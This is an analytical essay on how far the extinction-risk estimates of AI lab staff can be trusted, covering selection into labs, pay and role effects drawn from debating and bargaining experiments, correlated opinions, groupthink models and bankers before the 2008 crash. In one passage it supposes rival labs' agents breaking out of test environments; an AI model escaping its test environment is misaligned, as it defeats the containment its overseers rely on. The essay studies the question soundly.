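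Suppose 40 out of 200 forecasters are worried, and half of those 40 change careers. The worried share of the remaining forecasters drops from 20% to 11%, although nobody has found a flaw in the case for worrying. The same effect occurs in the first example. After the lab hires its 580 people, only 600 of the 9,420 researchers outside it are worried, or about 6%. Comparing the lab's 69% with that 6% makes the disagreement look bigger than it was before hiring, when 10% of the whole field was worried.

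This is a fair reply, but many worried people would have to leave a group to make it look very calm. For the worried share of those 200 forecasters to fall from 20% to 2%, more than nine in ten of the worried forecasters would have to leave. Superforecasters also earn that title by predicting other things accurately, so nobody chose them for being calm about AI. Career changes might explain a modest gap between them and safety researchers, but probably not a very large one.

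Interest in AI risk also affects who becomes an expert on it. People who find the arguments for AI catastrophe silly will usually stop reading about them, while people who find them convincing may read for years, publish and become experts. Most experts on the risk would then be worried even if most first-time readers were unimpressed. People who are unconvinced may also be less likely to answer a survey about the risk.

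The most frightened people may also stay away from the labs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who fully accepted the arguments for doom did not start AI companies, and Bengio is now urging safety-minded staff to leave. If people who think catastrophe is nearly certain refuse to build AI, and people who think the idea is absurd avoid companies that talk about it often, a safety-minded lab will fill up with people in between, who worry about the risk but are hopeful enough to do the work. An estimate of 10 or 20% fits that outlook, so it should be common at a lab like Anthropic whether the evidence supports 0.1%, 10% or 90%.

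Anyone who can assume whatever joining and leaving rates they like can explain almost any difference in belief between two groups. If lab staff are more worried than tournament forecasters, for example, a critic can say that worried people joined the labs, and a defender can say that they left the tournaments. Without measured rates, we can't tell from either explanation which group is closer to the truth.

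### People who changed their minds after joining

Hiring and resignations can change a lab's average level of worry by changing who works there, but they can't explain why someone who joined unworried became worried. Such individual changes are therefore much better evidence that people learn something at the labs than the average level of worry is.

Suppose the lab in the first example questions its 580 recruits again after a year. It finds that 60 of the 180 who arrived unworried have become worried, and 20 of the 400 who arrived worried have stopped worrying. To count these changes accurately, the lab has to include people who have left. If 40 of the 60 newly worried recruits had resigned in protest and the lab surveyed only current staff, it would find 20 people who had become worried and 20 who had stopped worrying, and would wrongly conclude that the changes had balanced out.

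Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether people changed their minds because of the models, their colleagues or the news. A comparison with similar researchers outside the labs would help. If a third of unworried outsiders also became worried that year, we would have no evidence that working at a lab had made a difference.

Nobody seems to have published a count like this, but some people have described how their views changed. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote in a comment on the July statement that AI was moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago", and that he found the pace quite scary. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google testing what AI systems can do, called recent progress a shock. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and said she was surprised every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions".

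A good forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as much as by fast progress. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by fast progress, as Chan was, has been setting their predictions too low. If many of Chan's colleagues had the same experience, insiders would have been underestimating the speed of AI for years, whereas critics who suspect hype would expect them to have overestimated it.

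Other insiders describe changes they have seen. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote code by hand a year ago and now gives Claude high-level instructions. Outsiders can see some of this, since they can use Claude too, but they can't watch it speed up the training of its successor.

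These accounts are mostly about how fast AI is improving, which is where insiders have the best information but is only the first step towards extinction. None of these people gave a p(doom) from both before and after joining, so it isn't clear how much their surprise changed their view of the later steps. Some insiders were also reacting to public news. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning sign, though Meta had nothing to do with it. The same incident also changed the mind of Mowshowitz, who doesn't work at a lab. Before it, he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix its alignment problems.

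Cases of people becoming less worried are harder to find. Altman is one, at least in public, since he sounded much calmer in 2023 than he had in 2015. Running OpenAI may have taught him something reassuring, but he also had investors to think about. The events of July 2026 seem to have made him more worried again.

Kokotajlo became more hopeful on the day the statement appeared. He had earlier published probabilities for several ways the world might handle advanced AI, and Mowshowitz reports that he then gave the wiser ones higher probabilities, mostly because of that day's news. He had left OpenAI two years before and was responding to how people behaved, so his change of mind is not evidence that the technology looks safer from inside the labs.

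Few insiders who became less worried have turned up, perhaps partly because of where people have looked. A petition for the power to slow AI down will attract staff who have become more worried. An employee who joined Anthropic frightened and gradually relaxed would have had less reason to sign it, and no reason to resign in protest or post a thread like Coxon's.

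## How pay, role and self-justification shift sincere estimates

A researcher who joins an AI lab undecided about the risk soon has a salary, shares, a job title and a career decision to defend. Any of these could change what the researcher believes without making them dishonest. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want or need, usually without noticing that they are doing it.

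Someone who hopes AI is safe may search for reassuring papers and stop after finding a few. They may also remember a safety test that went well better than one that went badly. Uneven scrutiny is harder to spot. Suppose a lab has five reassuring test results and five alarming ones, and two in each group are flawed. A researcher who rechecks only the alarming results will correctly throw out two, leaving five reassuring results and three alarming ones. Checking all ten would have left three of each. The remaining evidence looks more reassuring than it should, even though the researcher did every check honestly. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous could make the same mistake in reverse.

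Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how pay, role and self-justification affect lab staff's risk estimates. Comparing staff with outsiders wouldn't isolate the effect of the job, because people choose where to work. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by assigning roles at random.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

Debating tournaments randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before speaking, debaters estimated how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was about how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in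 the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

Before the tournament, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side had the stronger case, each leaning towards its own side. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Experienced debaters were about half as biased as others on the facts, but just as biased about the strength of their case.

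Debaters' views shifted partly because they searched selectively for arguments. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they didn't fully allow for having looked harder on that side. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs.

Pay for persuading others can have a similar effect. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment with 688 people, some of whom learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants' confidence in their own performance rose by about 6 points. A chief executive who has to convince investors that a lab can handle superintelligence is in a similar position, unlike an engineer who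 rarely has to persuade anyone.

These shifts are small compared with the disagreements about AI. A gap of 7 points around 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which would turn a p(doom) of 10% into about 13%. A shift of that size can't explain why one person says 1% and another says 80%, unless years in a job change beliefs far more than 15 minutes of preparation does. They might, since a lab's policy staff argue for the same employer every week, while a debater may have to argue the opposite side in the next round. The researchers could follow the debaters only until the second day of each tournament, when most of the shift in factual beliefs remained. They leave open how long-lasting roles affect beliefs.

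### Bargainers who learned their role first

Whether people learn their role before or after reading the evidence also seems to matter. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, guessed the judge's award, and said what settlement they thought was fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees for every delay. Some people learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before reading the case, and others only after reading it and guessing the award.

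Pairs who knew their roles first were more likely to fail to reach a settlement. Knowing their roles first also widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,000, in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560. The sample was only 94, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction. The bias was about half as large as in the original, according to figures from Schwardmann and colleagues.

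This suggests that much of a role's effect on beliefs occurs while people are taking in evidence. Someone who studied AI risk for years before applying to a lab should therefore be harder to sway than someone who first thinks about it as an employee. This protection is only partial, because new evidence keeps arriving. An employee who formed a neutral view in 2023 still read about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face while holding shares in an AI company.

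The lawsuit was also simple compared with AI. In another bargaining experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein (*Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, 1992) found that people made more self-serving judgements when given more complicated background information. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier studies found self-serving judgements among lawyers as well as students.

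Real jobs last much longer than these experiments, but employers don't hire at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side listed the districts it considered comparable to its own. The study suggests the same bias in people doing their actual jobs. But as Autor notes, negotiators may have chosen their lists strategically, so the lists may not show what they believed.

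### Wishful thinking about shocks and losses

Lab staff might also play down the danger because it frightens them. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used five experiments with 1,714 people to test whether fear has this effect. In the first, 60 people saw a striped pattern flash on a screen and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answer couldn't change whether the shock came, so they had no practical reason to prefer either direction. The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

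On average across these four experiments, people identified 78.1% of harmless patterns correctly but only 69.8% of threatening ones. The 8.3-point difference measures wishful thinking. It was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest.

Engelmann and colleagues had begun with a simple model in which people trade comfort against accuracy:

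wishful thinking = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much anxiety matters to the person, q is the chance of harm if the threatening pattern appears, and Z is how bad the harm would be. M is the reward for being right, and λ is the mental difficulty of fooling oneself, which is greater when the evidence is clear. The model predicts that people will deceive themselves more when the possible harm is worse and less when the reward for accuracy is larger.

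The results gave little support to either prediction. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased wishful thinking by less than 3 points, which could have been chance. In the first three experiments, a much larger bonus for accuracy made people try harder but didn't reduce wishful thinking. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array had more red or blue dots, and a bigger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted the dots. A bigger bonus seems to have helped only when it led people to get better evidence.

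The evidence on superintelligence is about as ambiguous as it could be. Paying lab staff for accuracy probably wouldn't remove wishful thinking, even if somebody could score their answers. However, extinction would kill people outside the labs too, so the same fear should also lower outsiders' estimates. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that insiders are more prone to wishful thinking than anyone else.

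The experiments were also short, and participants could do nothing about the threat, whereas a safety researcher may hope to prevent it. Some participants were consistently pessimistic. In the fifth experiment, participants leaned slightly towards pessimism when the money at stake was a possible gain instead of a loss, so someone who thinks about AI mainly as a chance to become rich or cure diseases might not show the effect.

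### Which way each pressure pushes

Lab staff face several pressures that most outsiders don't. The directions below are informed guesses, since nobody has measured them.

| Pressure | Who probably feels it most | Likely effect on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that would lose value if the lab slowed down | Founders and early employees | Down |
| Wanting to feel innocent | People who make models more capable | Down |
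| A job that matters only if AI is dangerous | Safety researchers | Up |
| Respect for those who take the danger seriously | Staff at safety-minded labs | Up |
| Believing that one's own lab must get there first | Founders and people who joined for the mission | Towards the middle |

Owning shares in a lab pushes risk estimates down, because someone who concludes that the risk is intolerable should support a halt, which could make the shares worth much less. The wish to feel innocent also pushes estimates down, and it doesn't depend on money. Bengio, for example, played down the danger for years without a lab salary.

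Discovering that AI was never very dangerous would be wonderful news for the world, but it would make a safety researcher's years of work look unnecessary. Colleagues may also admire people who seem to grasp how serious the situation is. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some people give a high p(doom) to show commitment, and those people may come to believe their own estimates, as the debaters did.

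The belief that one's own lab must build powerful AI first may instead pull estimates toward the middle. If the risk were one in a million, there would be little need for an especially careful lab. If it were 95%, even a careful lab would be very hard to defend. Someone who wants to believe in the mission and keep the job needs a number in between, perhaps 10 or 20%. Fearful people could talk themselves down to that range, and relaxed people could talk themselves up to it.

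### What Carlsmith wrote on his way to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy since 2019, discussed many of these pressures in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), before they could affect him much. The essay explains why he was taking a job helping to design Claude's character. He gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway. He added that people can use that argument badly, for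 example when they really want "to be part of the action".

He expected the job to pressure his beliefs. He worried that the company might be an echo chamber, and that his salary and shares could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt it commercially. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or lose the value of his shares. He also pointed out that he had already published many of his main views. He had studied much of the evidence before taking the job, like the bargainers who read the case before learning their role.

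One commenter asked Carlsmith why he was taking any shares, since he might have to help judge whether a model was safe to release. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted some of it for donations and some for his own freedom, security and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that shares accounted for "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their thinking. They thought their social circle, their stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know mattered more. They could be right about the order, but introspection is a poor way to find out, because people can know about a bias in general and still not notice it in themselves. At the tournaments, experienced judges predicted that debaters would drift towards their assigned side, and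 debaters from the same community drifted anyway.

Giving the money away doesn't necessarily remove the motive. According to the same discussion, Anthropic matches relatively early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. An employee who has promised shares to an AI safety charity still has a reason to want the share price to rise, and may accept that reason more easily because it is unselfish.

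### Can anyone know the net direction?

Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority is evidence against assuming that pay is the strongest influence on insiders' estimates and makes them too low. Senior people usually own more shares, so if shares were the strongest influence, they should be the least concerned. If Marks is right, something else influences them more.

The pressure towards the middle makes sincere estimates harder to interpret, because it raises them if the actual risk is low and lowers them if it is high. An outsider would therefore have to know how large the risk is before correcting for the bias. Suppose that a researcher responding only to evidence would say 2% in a low-risk world and 50% in a high-risk one, but that the wish to justify both the mission and the job moves everyone's estimate nine-tenths of the way to 15%. The researcher will then say 13.7% in the low-risk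 world and 18.5% in the high-risk one. These answers are so close that small differences between people could hide which world they live in.

A single motive can also push different parts of an estimate in opposite directions. Shareholders have a financial motive to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, which makes their shares valuable, and that their company can control it. In an earlier example, an outsider gave the four steps to extinction probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. A shareholder might raise the first, that the capability arrives, to 70% and lower the second, that alignment fails, to 30%. The result would be 2.1%, almost the same as the outsider's, even though the shares had influenced both steps. An outsider would do better to ask about each step separately, and to be wary of a shareholder's confidence both that powerful AI is coming and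 that it will be safe.

Share sales could provide some evidence about whether owning shares lowers employees' estimates of risk. If it does, employees should become more worried on average after a company first lets them sell. Comparing those who sold with those who didn't wouldn't be enough, because people who were already growing worried might be more likely to sell. A lab could avoid this problem by surveying everyone before and after sales became possible, and comparing the change with any change among staff who owned few shares.

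Without such evidence, we don't know whether these pressures, on balance, raise or lower the risk estimates of lab staff as a group. The direction is easier to guess for individuals. An engineer with a large shareholding and no safety duties is probably under pressure to be calm about risk, while a safety researcher who works at a nonprofit and owns no shares is probably under pressure to be worried.

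### Admissions that cut against pay

Pressure to hold a belief mainly weakens statements of that belief as evidence. If some worried staff have talked themselves into feeling calm, as in the earlier example, the worry that remains is still just as good a sign of danger. Worry becomes a weaker sign if something has made calm staff worried. Owning shares may have the first effect, and working in safety may have the second. So alarm deserves more weight when it comes from a shareholder than from a safety researcher, and calm deserves more weight when it comes from the safety researcher.

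Many people at the labs are safety researchers who also own shares, and the two pressures don't cancel out. Suppose a safety job leaves 95% of staff worried in a high-risk world and 65% in a low-risk one, and owning shares then leads half of the worried people to stop worrying, leaving 47.5% and 32.5%. Worry is still only about 1.5 times as common in the high-risk world, because removing some of the worried people doesn't show which of the others would have been calm in a different job. By this reasoning, Coxon's alarm is somewhat better evidence than Hubinger's, because Coxon's work on pretraining would be valuable even if AI were harmless.

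Outsiders often can't tell whether someone's pay pushes them to overstate or understate risk. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay observed that many people think extinction warnings are good for business, so owning shares does little to make a warning more credible to the public. The commenter thought owning shares might help more inside a company, where an employee could tell colleagues that slowing down would cost them all money.

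Carlsmith's statements don't all deserve the same weight. His admission that no company has an adequate plan makes his new job harder to defend and could lower the value of his shares if people acted on it. But he had spent years writing about the danger, so a high estimate fits his earlier career, and announcing that the risk was small would have been more awkward. His view that Anthropic is probably good for the world deserves the least weight, because it fits his financial interests and justifies his decision to work there. He wrote that he was less sure of this view than he would like to be.

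## How far lab staff form their views independently

After allowing for pay and role, an outsider still has to decide how many separate opinions the labs' staff hold between them. People who work together read the same things and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the thousandth worried employee adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first few. It would therefore be wrong to treat each worried employee as independent evidence. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten of them would raise a 5% probability of living in the high-risk world to 75%, and a thousand would make it practically certain.

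### Why a thousand opinions can be worth five

The effective sample size is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as a larger number of correlated ones. For n opinions with an average correlation of r,

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 1,000 opinions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. The average of n independent guesses, each with variance v, has variance v/n, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Errors cancel less when they are correlated, and if each pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent guesses whose average would have the same variance. It cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.2, the guesses of even a million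 employees would be equivalent to no more than five independent guesses.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a model in which each person sometimes copies the same opinion leader and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as good a judge as everyone else, the correlation between two people's opinions is the square of the share of the time each person copies. A correlation of 0.2 may sound low, but in this model it means each person copies the leader about 45% of the time.

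| How often each person copies the leader | Correlation | Ten people are worth | A thousand people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 22% | 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 45% | 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 71% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) observed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

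The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that each opinion gets equal weight, and it uses one average correlation for every pair of people. That correlation must be between their errors. A thousand people who each see a fire and shout agree because there is a fire, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. The formula also measures only how much the average would vary. If every employee overestimates the risk by ten points, the average will be ten points too high, however large the effective sample size.

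The correlation between people's answers is a poor guide to whether a majority is right. Suppose a thousand people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being correct, and the correlation between their answers is 0.2. Their average answer then varies about as much as that of five independent people, whose majority would be right 68% of the time. But if the correlation arises because each person separately copies a leader 45% of the time, only about a third of them answer correctly when the leader is wrong, so the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes another arrangement with the same correlation, in which everybody copies a single answer on a fifth of occasions and thinks independently on the rest. That majority would be right about 92% of the time. An outsider therefore needs to know how people influence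 each other as well as how much.

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated lab staff's errors are. Researchers could do this with staff forecasts of AI abilities, once the results are in. They can't do it with estimates of extinction risk, because close agreement could come from good evidence or from a shared mistake. Several signatories of the July 2026 statement had been surprised by how fast AI was improving. Correlated errors could explain this, but a petition about pacing AI would also attract people who had been surprised.

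### Shared arguments, copying and approval

Two researchers who have never met can make the same mistake if they learned it from the same essay. If a well-known argument that superintelligence would be lethal has a flaw that clever readers usually miss, it will mislead readers at every company, and interviewing more of them won't reveal the flaw.

People can also reach a wrong conclusion by sensibly copying each other, which the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called an information cascade in 1992. For example, researchers might decide one after another whether to call the risk high or low. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not why. If the first two say "high", the third should say "high" too, even if their own evidence points to "low", because two pieces of evidence outweigh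 one. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after.

If researchers answer in turn and follow their own evidence whenever the earlier choices are evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A majority of a thousand researchers who answered independently would almost never be wrong. An outsider who sees a thousand people in a row say "high" has only the first two people's evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4.

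A cascade like this depends on people revealing very little about their evidence. Suppose instead that the researchers all start at 50% and state their probabilities. The first says 70%, and the second says either 84% or 50%, so the third can work out what both of them saw. AI researchers often share their p(doom) and argue about their reasons, so cascades should be less common in their conversations than when they decide whether to sign a petition after seeing colleagues' names on it.

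People may also agree because they want approval. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes between following others because they may know more and following them because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Someone who agrees only to avoid an argument at lunch may still disagree privately, so outsiders will hear more agreement than there is. The private disagreement may not last, though, if people come to believe what they keep saying, as the debaters did.

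### What happens when people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006 (the answer was 198). The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, every individual answer for others, and nothing for the rest.

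In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates moved closer together when they could see other people's answers. The group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate, but the students became more confident. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of a government that asks several specialists for advice and gains confidence because their answers are close together, even though they are all close to the wrong number.

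Those students saw numbers but not the reasons behind them. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) let students in groups of eight to ten explain their answers in an online chat for 90 seconds. Their individual answers then improved on 12 of the 16 questions, whereas students who answered twice on their own didn't improve on any. The groups that talked also moved closer to consensus.

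The two findings are compatible. If two people guess 80 and 140 when the truth is 100, and then both settle on 110, each has moved closer to the truth, but their average is still 110. An outsider who hears only the later answers also misses the gap between 80 and 140, which showed how uncertain the pair were. Similarly, years of discussion at a lab may make any one employee's opinion more informative than it would otherwise have been, while greatly reducing how much the next 999 opinions add.

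### How denial can spread without copying

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) uses an economic model to show how a group could deceive itself even if nobody learned anything from anybody else. Everyone in the model gets the same news about a joint project. While they wait to find out how it ends, expecting a bad outcome is unpleasant. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on.

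Whether people face bad news depends partly on how their colleagues' denial affects them. Colleagues who ignore the news and keep working on something still worthwhile make the situation less bad, so the truth becomes easier to face. But if the work is harmful, continuing it makes the situation worse and gives everyone else a stronger reason to ignore the news too. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

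Let q be the chance of good news, H the project's value after good news, and L its value after bad news, which is negative if the project has become harmful. Let d be the share of each person's outcome that depends on what the others do. For people with moderately strong feelings about the future, shared realism and shared denial can both sustain themselves if

(1 − q) × (H − L) < d × (−L)

If the chance of good news is 90%, and the value is 1 after good news and −2 after bad, the left side is 0.3, so d only has to exceed 0.15. Two identical groups could then hear the same bad news and reach opposite beliefs.

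Bénabou thinks the risk of groupthink is greatest in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually make money, carry a small chance of disaster and give their members few ways out. A frontier AI lab fits this description well, partly because leaving the company doesn't protect anyone from extinction. A researcher who takes that danger seriously also has to accept that rival labs are making it worse, which is a reason not to think about it.

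In the model, leaders' beliefs spread to their subordinates because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than the other way round. If the same is true in a lab, a frightened chief executive could make it easier for employees to admit that they are frightened, but their agreement would then be weak evidence that the chief executive is right.

In the main version of the model, people can deny bad news but have no reason to invent it, so the model could explain why a lab was too calm but not why one was too worried. When Bénabou published it, nobody had formally studied this kind of self-deception across a whole firm or market, and the supporting evidence came largely from case studies and official inquiries.

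### What Jasmine Sun heard from lab researchers

The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each. In June 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the researchers' reasons for building AI varied a good deal. Many hoped it would end disease and poverty. Many also thought somebody would build it anyway, and some wanted shares in an AI company in case their own labour lost its value. A few influential people she met elsewhere in the AI world didn't seem to mind whether humans stayed in charge.

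They agreed much more about jobs. Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all of them had no idea, because they expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. The group included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, so shared ideology probably doesn't explain the answer, but shared experience might. Sun points out in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) that software is the only job most AI researchers have ever had, and that most jobs are much harder to automate. If they are all generalising from programming, interviewing more AI researchers would produce the same mistaken answer.

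Sun also said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers, though she didn't say how many held it. Colleagues seem to encourage people to express that belief in some workplaces and discourage it in others. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, summarises her as saying that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for pessimists who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Where people fear that label, frightened engineers keep quiet to fit in. Each concludes that the others are calm, and outsiders hear less alarm than there is.

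But Sun was mostly describing investors and start-ups, and said the stigma was "less true at the AI labs", where plenty of people could be called doomers. She thinks technical safety work has high status among researchers, partly because people like Hinton, who made some of the biggest breakthroughs, support it. She added that an executive might pretend to care about safety because the best researchers wouldn't join otherwise. An engineer who leaves a start-up for Anthropic may therefore move from a place that discourages worry to one that rewards it. If the engineer had expressed the same fear at the start-up, it would be better evidence that they had found a real reason for it.

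### The safety leaders' 25%

Many safety researchers at the labs belong to a wider community of people who work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for that community's leaders, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because people understood the question differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such disempowerment might not make the future bad.

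If those 59 people had made independent errors, the standard error of their mean, a measure of how far chance might have moved it, would be about 3 percentage points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, their answers would give as much information about the mean as those of fewer than five independent people, and the standard error would be at least 11 points. Their errors could be correlated even though their answers vary widely, because a mistake they all share would shift every answer by the same amount and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

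One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of the best-known people who held those ideas, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the group was selective, but thought many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Attendees' votes had also soon decided which memos were most prominent.

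The complaint about the memos applies more to another of the survey's results. Several widely read memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. A few hours of reading could well change someone's priorities, but it is less likely to explain the 25% figure, because the respondents had thought about the risk for a living. Selection could explain that figure more easily, and nobody in the published sample gave an answer below 5%.

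### Agreement between rivals, and with Hinton

More than a thousand employees of rival companies signed the July statement, and Hinton and Bengio, who work for none of them, have given similar warnings. The culture of any one company can't easily explain this agreement. It is probably the best reply to the charge of groupthink, but it is weaker if all these people rely on the same sources.

Take four labs with 250 worried employees each. If the correlation is w between two people at the same lab and b between people at different labs, then

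effective sample size = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 249w + 750b)

When w is 0.2 and b is zero, the thousand employees provide as much evidence as about 20 independent people, five from each lab. If b is 0.1, they provide as much as about 8. If b is also 0.2, they provide as much as about 5, the same as if they all worked for one company.

b is probably well above zero, because staff move between the labs, as Leike and Coxon did, and researchers across the industry attend the same conferences. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said she kept seeing people at NeurIPS, one of the biggest conferences, discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and rarely heard about more immediate harms such as chatbot addiction. If she is right, researchers at many institutions are focusing on the same few risks.

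However, rival labs run separate experiments on separate models. If two companies each find that their own agents break out of test environments, the second finding is a check on the first. So b should be lower for questions a lab can investigate itself, such as how well its alignment methods work, than for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, where staff at every lab rely on much the same public arguments.

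Sun suggests that journalists test a concern by also asking people outside the companies. If outsiders share it without a financial reason to, as many do about cyberattacks and biological weapons, it probably isn't hype. This is a good test for financial motives but not for shared sources, since a professor with no financial stake may have read the same essays as an engineer at Anthropic.

Bengio changed his mind about the risk in response to arguments from within his field and to ChatGPT, which anyone could use, so his alarm adds no private data. It does add the judgement of a very able researcher who badly wanted the warnings to be wrong. LeCun isn't worried, so a career in deep learning doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

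Hinton, a former Google employee, is harder to count as an outside witness. If Sun is right that Hinton's support gives safety work much of its standing, some lab staff are worried, or willing to admit it, partly because Hinton is worried. Citing him as independent confirmation of the staff's view then counts some of his opinion twice.

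## How insiders' beliefs about risk fared in other fields

Selection, pay and shared opinions could all distort what AI lab staff believe, but an outsider can't infer from this how often insiders misjudge a risk. Bankers, rocket engineers and biologists have also had to judge the dangers of their own work. In some of those cases we now know what happened, and in others we can compare insiders' judgments with those of experts who worked elsewhere.

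### Bankers who bought houses before the crash

House prices across twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had fed the boom by bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments, a practice called securitisation. Lawsuits after the crash uncovered emails in which bankers called these products garbage, and many people concluded that Wall Street had seen the crash coming.

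Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own money. They took 400 mid-level managers from the 2006 attendance list of the securitisation industry's main conference and used public records to trace the homes they owned from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they traced the homes of 400 stock analysts, who worked for similar financial firms but didn't cover housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash might have sold a home in time. Timing a sale is hard, but they could at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

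On average the managers did neither. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of this kind per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjustment for age and the number of homes already owned, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers' housing portfolios also underperformed the analysts' by 4.5 percentage points over the decade. Managers whose firms sold the mortgage products lost more through badly timed trades than managers whose firms bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known they were selling bad products.

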